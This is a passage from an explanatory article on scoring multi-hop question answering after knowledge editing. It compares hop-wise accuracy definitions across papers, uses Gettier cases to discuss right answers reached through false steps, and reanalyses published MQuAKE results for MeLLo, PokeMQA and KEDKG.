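Further edits cause the same problem even if the question stays the same. Suppose a second invented edit puts Arsenal in Asia. A model whose intermediate answer was Arsenal would look up where Arsenal is, find the edit and change its answer. A model whose intermediate answer was Barcelona would look up where Barcelona is, so an edit memory would have nothing relevant to return. The model would still answer Europe, and its earlier correct answer would not have revealed this weakness.

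A wrong path can also mislead a person who reads the steps. Gu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning of a method with a high Hop-Acc "can serve as a more reliable explanation" of its answers. But a reader of the run that puts Messi at Inter Miami, and Inter Miami in Europe, gets a right answer and two false facts. Checking the answer against another source makes this worse, because the answer is right and the steps then look more trustworthy. Most people would notice that Miami isn't in Europe, but an outdated fact is harder to catch because it used to be true and the reader may remember it that way.

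### When only the answer matters

A user who asks which continent Messi's club is on wants to know the continent, and may have no reason to care how the model got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a similar example, from John Hawthorne, of how people ordinarily talk about knowledge. If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it seems natural just to count the students who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons.

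The objection is right in one kind of situation. If the questions people will ask resemble the test questions, with the same relations in the same proportions and similar changes to the facts, then A is a better forecast of how often they will get a right answer than h is. The lucky paths will go on being lucky at the same rate. Anyone who corrected method X's score from 0.70 to 0.40 would underestimate how well it will serve these users. (Even here, a user who asks once doesn't get MQuAKE's three tries.)

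But benchmarks seldom resemble use that closely. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, and that 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. MQuAKE-CF is especially far from real use. Its edits are invented, and no user will ask for the headquarters of James Watt's employer on the premise that he created WALL-E. A good score on it matters only for what it suggests about other questions, and a model that reached its answers by luck can't be expected to do as well on those.

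The objection also doesn't apply to people who have to check a system rather than use it. Suppose the operator of a football site has just updated Messi's club and wants to know whether the model has picked up the change. The continent in the model's answer won't show this, so the operator has to ask about the club itself or look at the steps. Someone investigating a complaint has to do the same to find out which record was out of date.

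### Gettier cases and harmless false steps

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a person can know something by reasoning from a false premise. Their debate is useful for deciding how strict a check on intermediate steps should be.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) argues against the view that a person knows something if they believe it, it is true and they are justified in believing it. In its best-known case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know it. He reached it through a false premise,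 much as a model might reach the right answer, Europe, through a wrong intermediate answer, Barcelona.

Michael Clark replied in the same year that a belief counts as knowledge only if all the grounds for it are true, and all the grounds for those grounds are true as well. This rules out Smith's belief as knowledge, because it relied on the false claim that Jones would get the job. Hop-Acc applies much the same rule to a chain of facts.

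Clark's rule allows some lucky beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is actually a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog is nearby, out of his sight. He is right that there is a dog in the field, and arguably he didn't infer this from anything false. A model could likewise guess Arsenal, correctly place the club in Europe, and pass a check of its intermediate facts.

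The rule also seems to exclude too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* calls a ban on any false evidence far too demanding, since it would leave people with hardly any knowledge. Ted Warfield made this point in 2005 with cases of what he called knowledge from falsehood. In one, a man's watch is a couple of minutes off. It shows a time just before three, and from that exact time he concludes that he isn't late for his meeting at seven. The exact time is wrong, but surely he knows that he isn't late.

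Montminy (2014), in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, agrees that the man plausibly knows this but denies that the false premise gave him the knowledge. The man also has good evidence for a nearby truth, that it is about three o'clock, and this is enough to support his conclusion. Warfield and Montminy disagree about which premise gave him the knowledge, but someone grading reasoning doesn't have to settle that. Montminy's reply suggests a useful test, which is to replace the false step with a nearby truth that the reasoner had good grounds for and see whether the conclusion still follows.

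The miscalculation in *LogiNumSynth* passes this test because the later step only required the number to be greater than −69, and the model's working gave ample grounds for that. The Barcelona run fails because the model's only ground for the nearby truth, that Messi plays for a European club, was a club that was already wrong before the edit.

How much this matters depends on what a check covers. Of the 154 right answers that Yeadon and colleagues collected, a rule against any false step would have rejected 24 (16%), though only two of them lacked a sound argument. A check on only the entities in a chain of facts is narrower. It would not penalize a wrong birth year for James Watt, because no later hop uses the year. Each entity on the path, however, becomes the subject of the next sub-question, so a wrong entity is much more likely to undermine the answer than a wrong aside. Requiring an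 exact match can still be too strict. If the gold path has the United Kingdom and a model writes England before correctly naming London as the capital, the mistake is minor.

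## How hop-wise accuracy is computed, and what else goes by that name

Hop-Acc is the share of cases in which the path in the model's output exactly matches the gold path. For the WALL-E question, the gold path is WALL-E, James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing. An output with a different creator for WALL-E, or no creator, fails even if its final answer is Beijing.

Later papers use "hop-wise accuracy" or a similar name for several other quantities. Some of these are far higher than multi-hop accuracy, which is impossible for Hop-Acc as Gu and colleagues defined it.

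### From the model's text to a stated path

PokeMQA's prompt teaches the model its fixed format through four demonstrations. In the one about Ivanka Trump's spouse, each sub-question has a full-sentence answer, such as "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", and then a line that ends with the bare name of the entity, in this case Canada. The last line gives the final answer. The model copies this layout when it works on a new question, and the scoring goes as follows:

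1. Give the model the demonstrations and one of the case's three phrasings, and let it work until it writes a final answer.
2. Collect the entity at the end of each of these lines, in order.
3. Put the subject of the question in front. This gives the stated path.
4. Compare the stated path with the gold path. They match only if they have the same length and the same entity at every position.
5. Do the same for the other two phrasings. The case counts as right if at least one of the three stated paths matches.
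6. Divide the number of right cases by the number of cases.

In symbols, let G_i be the gold path of case i, and let P_i1, P_i2 and P_i3 be the stated paths for its three phrasings. With N cases,

Hop-Acc = (1/N) × (number of cases i in which P_i1 = G_i or P_i2 = G_i or P_i3 = G_i).

The whole match has to come from a single phrasing, so a model can't combine the right creator from one attempt with the right employer from another.

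The rule of three tries also hides some lucky answers. Suppose a model takes the right path on one phrasing of the WALL-E question and reaches Beijing by wrong paths on the other two. The case still counts as right on both scores. So the difference between multi-hop accuracy and Hop-Acc is the share of cases in which the model got at least one right answer but never took the right path. The share of individual runs with a right answer and a wrong path could be higher.

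MeLLo's output needs a little more care, because a tentative answer that the model later replaces doesn't belong on the stated path. The output's layout also affects which path a program extracts. In Gu and colleagues' Buckcherry example, the model answers that the band comes from the United States. The search returns an edit about the American head of state, and the model then writes Joe Biden on the line meant for the intermediate answer. A program that reads only that line gets the path Buckcherry, Joe Biden, and misses the United States, even though it appears in the text.

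Hop-Acc compares entities and ignores relations. A model could falsely write that James Watt founded the University of Glasgow, which was founded about three centuries before he was born, and still have the right entity in the right position. A chain of facts determines its path, as Gu and colleagues note, but many different facts can connect the same two entities. A matching path is therefore strong evidence that the stated facts are true, but not proof.

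### Two aims in one number

Gu and colleagues wanted Hop-Acc to measure two things: whether the model follows the demonstrations by splitting the question step by step, and whether it gets the desired answer at each step. A failure at either makes the whole case fail. On the WALL-E question, any of these would do it:

- The model skips the sub-question about Watt's employer.
- It asks all three sub-questions but names the wrong employer.
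- The scope detector misses the edit about James Watt, so the model names Andrew Stanton.
- The model finds every entity but leaves out the line on which the program expects to read one of them.

These failures need different fixes. Better demonstrations might fix the first, and a model that knows more about James Watt might name the right employer. The missed edit is a search error, and the missing line could be harmless. A developer can't tell from a Hop-Acc of 30% which of these to work on.

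Hop-Acc is stricter than it needs to be to catch wrong intermediate facts, since a model that skips a hop or ignores the required layout may have used only true facts. A failed case shows only that the model didn't write down the expected sequence of entities.

### Why free-form reasoning has no Hop-Acc

Gu and colleagues restrict Hop-Acc to models that answer a sequence of sub-questions. They tested the weight-changing methods on Llama-2-7B with a decomposition prompt, which has the model break the question into sub-questions, and a chain-of-thought prompt, which has it reason in its own words before it answers. They report Hop-Acc only for the decomposition prompt.

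Free-form text is hard to turn into a path because it can name entities that aren't on the path and leave out ones that are. A model might write: "Andrew Stanton directed WALL-E, but the update makes James Watt its creator, and his university now has its headquarters in Beijing." The reasoning is sound, but a program that simply listed the names would get WALL-E, Andrew Stanton, James Watt, Beijing. That list includes Stanton, whom the update replaced, and misses the University of Glasgow, which appears only as "his university". A human reader or another language model could recover the intended path, but the score would then also depend on that reader's judgement.

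The decomposition layout can change how well a model answers, so making every model use it doesn't solve the problem. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on one case's edits at a time, had a multi-hop accuracy of 22.3% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 28.2% with the decomposition prompt. Its Hop-Acc of 7.3% describes only its behaviour under the decomposition prompt, so we can't tell from these figures how often its free-form reasoning went through the right facts.

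### Why Hop-Acc cannot exceed multi-hop accuracy

Suppose that the stated path for some phrasing matches the gold path. The last entity on the gold path is the correct final answer, so the model has also answered that phrasing correctly. Every case that counts towards Hop-Acc therefore counts towards multi-hop accuracy too, and

Hop-Acc ≤ multi-hop accuracy.

The bound also holds under the rule of three tries, as long as both scores use the same three runs. All 44 pairs of the two scores in Gu and colleagues' main results satisfy it.

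The proof assumes that the last entity on the stated path is also the model's final answer. PokeMQA's layout has the model write this entity twice, once for the last sub-question and once as the final answer, but a model could write Beijing the first time and China the second. A program that takes the path from the sub-questions and the answer from the final line would then mark the path right and the answer wrong.

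The answer check also has to accept every name the path check accepts. If the path check allows "Peking" for Beijing and the answer check doesn't, a case can pass on the path and fail on the answer. A stricter path check doesn't cause this problem, since it can only lower Hop-Acc. The bound can also fail if the two scores come from separate runs and the model's output varies at random.

These slips should be uncommon. They might explain a Hop-Acc about a point above multi-hop accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

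### Four runs on the WALL-E question

The table below shows scores for four constructed runs. Each run is a separate case with a single phrasing, so the rule of three tries does not apply. The last two columns show two versions of a more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each correct intermediate or final entity. One version compares the stated path with the gold path position by position. The other gives credit for every entity on the gold path that appears anywhere in the stated path.

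| Run | Stated path after WALL-E | Right answer? | Path matches? | Credit by position | Credit by entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wrong creator | Andrew Stanton, University of Glasgow, Beijing | yes | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| No creator | University of Glasgow, Beijing | yes | no | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Wrong headquarters | James Watt, University of Glasgow, Glasgow | no | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
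| Total | | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Multi-hop accuracy is 75% and Hop-Acc is 25%. Average per-hop accuracy is 58% by position and 75% by entity. So the same four pieces of text can give a "hop-wise" score of 25%, 58% or 75%, depending on the definition.

The whole difference between the two averages comes from the run that omits the creator, James Watt. Leaving him out moves every later entity up one place, so the University of Glasgow appears where Watt should be, and Beijing where the university should be. Comparing by position gives no credit for either, while comparing by entity gives credit for both. But comparing by entity would also give full marks to a model that listed the right entities in the wrong order or mixed them in with wrong ones.

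Partial credit distinguishes a model that gets two hops right from one that gets none, but it doesn't show whether the final answer is right. The run with the wrong headquarters scores the same as the run with the wrong creator, though only the second ends in Beijing. If every run got only the headquarters wrong, the average per hop would be 67% while multi-hop accuracy would be zero.

The average accuracy per hop doesn't determine Hop-Acc either. Suppose each hop of a three-hop question is right in 90% of runs. If no run has more than one failure, 30% of runs contain a failure and Hop-Acc is 70%. If all three hops fail in the same runs, only 10% of runs contain a failure and Hop-Acc is 90%. If the failures are independent, Hop-Acc is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

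One wrong answer in a chain tends to make later answers wrong too, because each answer sets up the next sub-question. For example, a model that misses the edit about James Watt and writes Andrew Stanton, Pixar, Emeryville has made only one mistake, but the run gets no credit on either average because all three entities differ from those on the gold path.

### Asking about each fact separately

If a tester asked this model "Who employed James Watt?" and "Where does the University of Glasgow have its headquarters?", it might answer both correctly. *MQuAKE* used separate questions like these to score models before Gu and colleagues introduced Hop-Acc. Its instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which the model correctly recalls every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. A related score, single-hop accuracy, counts each answer individually. A model that gets two of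 the three WALL-E facts right has a single-hop accuracy of 67% on that case but fails it on instance-wise accuracy.

The question about James Watt's employer already contains the name James Watt. The tester has done the work of finding the intermediate entity, so the model doesn't have to connect the facts. Nor does it have to answer the multi-hop question, so a high instance-wise accuracy can go with a very low multi-hop accuracy. In *MQuAKE*'s experiments on the small open model GPT-J, the model edited with MEMIT recalled every fact in 91.3% of the MQuAKE-CF cases but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. On MQuAKE-T the figures were 98.9% and 0.3%. (A chain-of-thought prompt raised the accuracies to 11.8% and 4.8%.)

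Even an unedited model can recall every fact in a chain and still get the multi-hop question wrong. *MQuAKE* excluded every chain with a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall, so GPT-J's instance-wise accuracy before editing was 100% by construction, but its multi-hop accuracy was 40.5%.

*MQuAKE* presents instance-wise accuracy as a point of reference, on the grounds that a model has to know each fact to answer the multi-hop question. This is true only of a model that reasons through the whole chain. A model can also reach the right answer by luck without knowing every fact, so instance-wise accuracy isn't a strict upper limit on multi-hop accuracy.

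It is closer to an upper limit on Hop-Acc. To match the gold path, a model must produce James Watt, then the University of Glasgow, then Beijing, in reply to much the same questions that the tester would ask. A model that does this in sequence will usually also answer correctly when asked the questions one at a time, though it may not, because the wording and surrounding text differ.

If instance-wise accuracy is high but Hop-Acc is low, missing facts are probably not the main problem, and a developer should check how the model splits the question or whether the program can read the model's steps.

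### A hop-wise accuracy of 90.6%

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Hop-wise Answering Accuracy", the same full name that Gu and colleagues gave Hop-Acc. The paper introduces an editing method that trains a model on exercises that require it to use each new fact. For example, if an edit gives a person Japanese citizenship, an exercise might say that a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then ask which page discusses the person's country.

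On MQuAKE-CF with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method scores 90.6% on hop-wise accuracy and 57.3% on multi-hop accuracy. ROME scores 86.8% and 17.6%. If 86.8% of the cases had stated paths that matched the gold path, at least 86.8% would also have had the right final answer. The hop-wise score is higher in 59 of the 66 pairs of scores in Yao and colleagues' two main results tables, which is far too many to be explained by parsing or naming errors.

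The paper's text points to a simpler explanation, that Yao and colleagues most likely asked the model about each fact separately. They define the score as "correctness at each reasoning step", which could mean several things, but when they discuss the results, they describe the same scores as accuracy on single-hop questions. They also say that they concentrate on direct reasoning, in which the model answers without writing out its steps, so there is no stated path to compare. They credit both of their scores to the 2023 MQuAKE paper, which has instance-wise accuracy but no Hop-Acc. It isn't clear whether they averaged over facts or required every fact in a case to be right.

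This is a reasonable measure for their purpose, which is to show that edited models know the new facts but still fail to combine them. They describe a model that can name Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship and the capital of Russia, but can't name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. A large gap between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy is good evidence of this failure.

Someone who reads the number as Hop-Acc would conclude that the model reasoned through the right entities in 90.6% of cases, when the bound allows at most 57.3%. They would also misread the gap between the number and multi-hop accuracy. Hop-Acc is lower than multi-hop accuracy when the model answers some questions correctly without reasoning through the right entities, whereas single-hop accuracy is higher than multi-hop accuracy when the model fails to answer some questions even though it knows the facts.

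### A formula that differs from its source

Ali, Daftardar and colleagues (2024), in *MQA-KEAL*, translated MQuAKE into Arabic and built an editing method for it. They say that they calculate hop-wise accuracy in the same way as Gu and colleagues, and they give a formula. In plain notation, a case scores 1 if

f(s, r) = o for every triple (s, r, o) on the edited path,

and 0 otherwise, where f is the edited model. For the WALL-E case this requires f(WALL-E, creator) = James Watt, f(James Watt, employer) = University of Glasgow, and f(University of Glasgow, headquarters location) = Beijing.

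In the formula, the model receives the correct subject at every hop, so a model that answered Andrew Stanton to the first question would still be asked about James Watt in the second. Taken literally, the formula therefore computes instance-wise accuracy, which can exceed multi-hop accuracy. It also omits the three phrasings, which Ali and colleagues include in their formula for multi-hop accuracy.

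However, their results look more like Hop-Acc, because the hop-wise score is lower than multi-hop accuracy in every pair they report. For example, with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on the translated MQuAKE-CF, their method has a multi-hop accuracy of 30.1% and a hop-wise accuracy of 24.6% when one case's edits apply. Their method produces an answer at each hop, so a program could have compared these answers with the gold path. The program may have done what Gu and colleagues describe, and the formula may be a loose summary of it, but the results can't prove this, since instance-wise accuracy could also be lower than multi-hop accuracy.

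### Keeping the rule but accepting more names

The hop-wise score for picture questions in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark is close to the original idea, in that a case fails if any step is wrong. The main change is that an answer may match any name in a list of Wikidata aliases, which averages between nine and ten names per answer. A model that writes "Buenos Ayres" instead of "Buenos Aires" therefore gets credit.

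With the model LLaVA and the original pictures, the paper's method has a hop-wise accuracy of 29.9% when aliases are accepted, but 13.0% when each answer must match a single name. More than half of the cases counted as fully correct therefore pass only because an alias is accepted.

When only listed names were accepted, LLaVA's multi-hop accuracy fell from 53.8% to 23.0%, about 43% of its former level, and its hop-wise accuracy fell by about the same proportion. One might expect hop-wise accuracy to fall further, because a path contains more entities and so gives the model more chances to use an unlisted name. If each correct entity had an 80% chance of appearing under its listed name, independently of the others, 80% of correct final answers would still be counted as correct, but only 51% of correct three-entity paths would. Perhaps most of the naming mismatches were in the final answers,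 which both scores check.

Yuan and colleagues don't make it entirely clear who supplies the sub-questions. In their own method, a language model writes them, but the benchmark also includes 11,773 sub-questions with answers, and they mention testing a model's ability to answer these. If a tester asked the benchmark's sub-questions separately, the score would be a form of instance-wise accuracy.

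The bound offers some evidence on this point. Yuan and colleagues' tables by question length contain 200 pairs of scores, and the hop-wise score is higher than multi-hop accuracy in only three. If each hop had been asked as a separate question, the hop-wise score would probably have been higher much more often, as seems to have happened for Yao and colleagues.

The three exceptions all look like misprints. One version of the method has a hop-wise accuracy of 52.97% and a multi-hop accuracy of 50.54% on two-hop questions. But its overall multi-hop accuracy is 28.13%, which implies about 53% on the two-hop questions, since they make up 1,278 of the 4,819 questions. Somebody probably swapped the two numbers. The second exception is a two-hop accuracy of 0.46%, where the overall figure implies about 4.5%. The third is an accuracy of 19.12% on three-hop questions, for a version that scored above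 45% at every other length. So the bound can also help readers find errors in published tables.

### Counting the sub-questions

Wu and colleagues use "Hops acc" for a much weaker measure, which checks only whether the model wrote as many sub-questions as the benchmark's chain has hops. Three of the four constructed runs have the right number, so Hops acc would be 75%. Multi-hop accuracy is also 75%, but it counts different runs. It includes the run with no creator, which has the right answer but the wrong number of sub-questions. Hops acc instead includes the run with the wrong headquarters, which has the right number but the wrong answer. A model that wrote Andrew Stanton, Pixar and Emeryville would be marked correct on Hops acc even though all three entities are wrong.

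This would be a bad replacement for Hop-Acc, but Wu and colleagues don't use it alone. They report three other scores for the written steps:

- "Format acc" is the share of outputs that follow the required layout.
- "Sub acc" is the accuracy of the intermediate answers.
- "Similarity" compares the wording of the model's sub-questions with the benchmark's. A program turns both into vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction.

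Together, these scores separate failures that Hop-Acc combines. If Hops acc is low, the model is splitting questions wrongly. If Hops acc is high but Sub acc is low, it is asking the right number of questions but getting the answers wrong. After training, the paper's model scored 94.9% on Hops acc and 87.2% on Sub acc, which suggests that the answers had become the weaker part.

Wu and colleagues also use versions of these scores as training rewards, where partial credit helps. Their reward for intermediate answers is proportional to the share that are correct. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the model would get the same reward for two correct answers out of three as for none, so it would have less to learn from.

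The scores don't guarantee anything about a single run. Suppose Hops acc and Sub acc are both 90%, and Sub acc is an average over answers. The wrong answers might be concentrated in a few runs or spread over many, and Hop-Acc could be quite different in the two cases.

### The definitions side by side

In the table, "who finds the entities" refers to the intermediate entities, such as James Watt. If the tester finds them, the model can score well without connecting any facts.

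| Score | Used by | What counts as right | Who finds the entities | Can it exceed multi-hop accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop-Acc | Gu and colleagues | A case in which every entity is right and in order, for at least one phrasing | The model | No, if both scores use the same runs and names |
| Instance-wise accuracy | *MQuAKE* | A case in which the model recalls every fact separately | The tester | Yes |
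| Single-hop accuracy | Various papers | A single fact that the model recalls separately | The tester | Yes |
| H-Acc | Yao and colleagues | Probably facts that the model recalls separately | Probably the tester | Yes, in 59 of 66 pairs |
| H-Acc | Ali and colleagues | By the formula, a case in which the model recalls every fact separately | By the formula, the tester | By the formula yes, but it never does in the results |
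| H-Acc | Yuan and colleagues | A case in which every step is right, under any accepted name | Unclear, but probably the model | In 3 of 200 pairs, all probable misprints |
| Hops acc | Wu and colleagues | A run with the right number of sub-questions | Irrelevant to the score | Yes |
| Sub acc | Wu and colleagues | Correct intermediate answers | The model | Yes |

Numbers from different rows aren't comparable, and even two papers that claim to use the same definition can disagree widely. Gu and colleagues and Ali and colleagues both tested MeLLo on the English version of MQuAKE-T, using GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and applying one case's edits at a time. Gu and colleagues found a multi-hop accuracy of 88.1% and a Hop-Acc of 52.8%. Ali and colleagues found a lower multi-hop accuracy, 77.6%, but a much higher Hop-Acc, 71.1%. These differences could come from a different formula, a different prompt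 or a different way of reading MeLLo's intermediate answers. To compare a new method with MeLLo, researchers would have to run MeLLo again and score both methods with the same program.

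## What the gap between the two scores has shown

Gu and colleagues published the first pairs of multi-hop accuracy and Hop-Acc in December 2023. They tested Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on MQuAKE-CF-3K and MQuAKE-T. They ran each test once, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. The table shows the results with one case's edits applied at a time. "Off path" is the share of right answers for which the model did not write out the gold path, calculated as (accuracy − Hop-Acc) ÷ accuracy.

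| Model | Method | CF-3K accuracy | CF-3K Hop-Acc | CF-3K off path | T accuracy | T Hop-Acc | T off path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MeLLo | 57.4% | 28.8% | 50% | 88.1% | 52.8% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | PokeMQA | 67.3% | 56.4% | 16% | 77.0% | 68.1% | 12% |
| Vicuna | MeLLo | 22.7% | 7.0% | 69% | 42.2% | 1.1% | 97% |
| Vicuna | PokeMQA | 45.8% | 34.8% | 24% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 26% |
| Llama-2 | MeLLo | 33.6% | 9.9% | 71% | 97.7% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
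| Llama-2 | PokeMQA | 44.1% | 30.6% | 31% | 75.4% | 60.4% | 20% |

(For PokeMQA with GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-T, Gu and colleagues print an accuracy of 78.2% in one place and 77.0% in another. The table uses the lower figure.)

With GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-CF-3K, half of MeLLo's right answers came without following the gold path, compared with about one in six of PokeMQA's. PokeMQA leads MeLLo by 10 points on accuracy and by 28 points on Hop-Acc.

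On MQuAKE-T, the methods rank in opposite orders on the two scores for two of the three models. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo leads by 11 points on accuracy but trails by 15 on Hop-Acc. With Llama-2, it leads by 22 points on accuracy but trails by 60 on Hop-Acc. MeLLo on Llama-2 got the right answer in 1,825 of the 1,868 cases but wrote the gold path in 4.

Methods that change a model's weights also showed a gap. When the edits for 100 cases were applied at once, a fine-tuned Llama-2 gave the right answer in 71 of the 3,000 MQuAKE-CF-3K cases and ROME did so in 105, but each produced the gold path in only one case. An accuracy of 2% or 3% on this benchmark can therefore come almost entirely from right answers reached off the gold path, so differences between methods at that level mean very little.

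### How MeLLo scored 97.7%

MeLLo did better with Llama-2-7B than with GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2-7B was the weaker model. Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that MeLLo wasn't reasoning its way to the answers, and after examining its outputs in detail they concluded that it solved most questions by shortcuts. Their published example is the Buckcherry run, which comes from GPT-3.5 rather than Llama-2. Given a question about the head of state of the band's country of origin, the model copied "Joe Biden" from the edit it was shown and never generated the second sub-question. It had correctly found that the edit did not contradict its first answer, the United States, so under MeLLo's rules it should have kept that answer as the intermediate one.

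Each MQuAKE-T case has a single edit, so when only one case's edits are applied, the memory holds one sentence and the search returns it for every sub-question. If the edit belongs to the last hop, the model receives the final answer right after the first sub-question and only has to copy it.

Every fact in the Buckcherry run is true. The band is American, Biden is the head of state after the edit, and a reader could easily connect the two facts. The run fails Hop-Acc because the line that should name the intermediate answer doesn't mention the United States. If most of MeLLo's 1,821 off-path answers on Llama-2 were like this one, its Hop-Acc of 0.2% is very weak evidence about how often it used false facts.

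The right answer isn't good evidence of reasoning either. If the question had asked for the capital of Buckcherry's country, with the same edit in memory, a model that copies whatever the search returns would still have answered "Joe Biden".

Gu and colleagues count the edits and hops in MQuAKE-T but not how many edits fall on the last hop, so their counts don't show how often copying could work. A model that always copied the object of the edit would be right exactly when that object is the final answer. We can estimate how often this happens from the score only by assuming that copying produced nearly all of the 1,821 answers, which is what the estimate would help to prove. On that assumption, it happens in about 97% of the cases. A direct count would be better, but the closest one covers a different set of questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop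 Questions* (2026) uses a selection of two-hop MQuAKE questions in which 240 edits are in the first hop and 359, or 60%, in the second.

The position of the edit affects other methods differently. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports results for AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights, on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The edited models answered 30% to 58% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit was in the first hop, but only 2% to 12% when it was in the second. The question names only the first hop's subject, so the model has to work out the second hop's subject before it can use an edit there. For MeLLo with one edit in memory, an edit in the last hop is the easiest kind because it contains the answer. A comparison between the two types of method can therefore depend heavily on where a benchmark puts its edits.

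### What happens when the memory fills up

If copying explains many of MeLLo's right answers, adding irrelevant edits should remove mainly those answers, because the search will less often return the edit that contains the answer. Gu and colleagues also tested every method with the edits from all cases applied together, and their results fit this prediction well.

| Model and dataset | Method | Accuracy, one case's edits | Accuracy, all edits | Hop-Acc, one case's edits | Hop-Acc, all edits |
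|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CF-3K | MeLLo | 57.4% | 35.3% | 28.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CF-3K | PokeMQA | 67.3% | 45.9% | 56.4% | 39.8% |
| Llama-2, CF-3K | MeLLo | 33.6% | 17.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Llama-2, CF-3K | PokeMQA | 44.1% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, T | MeLLo | 97.7% | 62.6% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2, T | PokeMQA | 75.4% | 74.4% | 60.4% | 60.2% |

With Llama-2 on MQuAKE-CF-3K, MeLLo lost almost half of its accuracy but none of its Hop-Acc. With GPT-3.5, it lost 22 points of accuracy and 3.5 points of Hop-Acc. PokeMQA lost nearly as much accuracy with GPT-3.5, but most of its loss came from cases where it had written the gold path. These are net changes, so some cases may have improved while others got worse. Still, they are better evidence of copying than a single example, because they cover every case.

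The comparison also shows why the number of edits loaded at once matters. If a tester loads only one case's edits at a time, the search can hardly go wrong, so the accuracy score includes many answers that MeLLo would not have found with a realistic memory.

### Other figures for the same method

The extreme result for Llama-2 did not recur in *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024), which gives MeLLo 65.8% accuracy and 55.3% Hop-Acc with Llama-2 on MQuAKE-T, again with one case's edits applied at a time. With Vicuna, the scores are 60.7% and 48.6%, compared with the 42.2% and 1.1% that Gu and colleagues reported. In the newer figures, PokeMQA beats MeLLo on both scores with Llama-2, so the reversal disappears.

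It is hard to tell where the newer figures come from. Asterisks in the results table mark numbers taken from earlier papers. The Vicuna row for MeLLo has asterisks, but its numbers differ from those of Gu and colleagues. The Llama-2 row has none, even though its MQuAKE-CF-3K numbers match theirs to the second decimal place. Someone most likely reran MeLLo on some of the settings, with a different prompt or a different way of reading the intermediate answers.

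MeLLo's Hop-Acc is 0.2% in one paper and 55.3% in another, so the score reflects the particular prompt and parsing program at least as much as it reflects MeLLo. Plain accuracy can vary a lot between papers too. On the 3,000 MQuAKE-CF-3K cases with Llama-3.1-8B, PokeMQA scored 4.4% in *StepKE* (Lee, Jung and Lim, 2025) and 35.0% in *ALEX* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Differences in set-up, such as the number of edits in memory, might explain part of this.

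### Methods that write nearly every step

*Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced KEDKG, a method with a much smaller gap. A separate copy of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to split questions, writes all the sub-questions before any search begins. One example question is which continent the sport associated with Watford F.C. comes from. The fine-tuned model splits this into three questions: which sport the club is associated with, which country [ENT] was created in, and which continent [ENT] is located in. A program replaces each [ENT] with the previous answer. Under the edits in this case, football comes from Brazil and Brazil is in Africa, so the method answers Africa.

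The list of sub-questions is fixed in advance, so the model can't stop early when the search returns something that looks like the final answer, as it did in the Buckcherry run. TEMPLE-MQA, the method from the 2024 paper on temporal editing, also plans the whole path in advance, but by prompting a model with no special training. The table compares the three methods with one case's edits applied.

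| Model | Method | CF-3K accuracy | CF-3K Hop-Acc | T accuracy | T Hop-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | PokeMQA | 67.3% | 56.4% | 77.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | TEMPLE-MQA | 78.1% | 63.5% | 90.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | KEDKG | 68.0% | 65.3% | 78.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-2 | PokeMQA | 44.1% | 30.6% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-2 | TEMPLE-MQA | 68.3% | 59.5% | 77.6% | 64.9% |
| Llama-2 | KEDKG | 66.8% | 63.7% | 73.1% | 69.1% |

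Even among methods without MeLLo's extreme gap between the two scores, the ranking depends on which score is used. With GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE-CF-3K, KEDKG and PokeMQA differ by less than one point on accuracy but by nine on Hop-Acc. With Llama-2 on MQuAKE-T, PokeMQA has higher accuracy, but KEDKG has higher Hop-Acc. TEMPLE-MQA has higher accuracy than KEDKG in all four settings but lower Hop-Acc in three of them, though the TEMPLE-MQA figures come from a different team and are averages over four runs.

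Lu and colleagues credit KEDKG's small gap to fine-tuning on question splitting. That seems right, since TEMPLE-MQA plans in advance without such training and has a gap of 15 points on MQuAKE-CF-3K with GPT-3.5. But Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on other cases from MQuAKE-CF, which have the same kinds of chain as the test cases, so a high Hop-Acc for KEDKG partly reflects how well the model has learned to split questions the way MQuAKE does.

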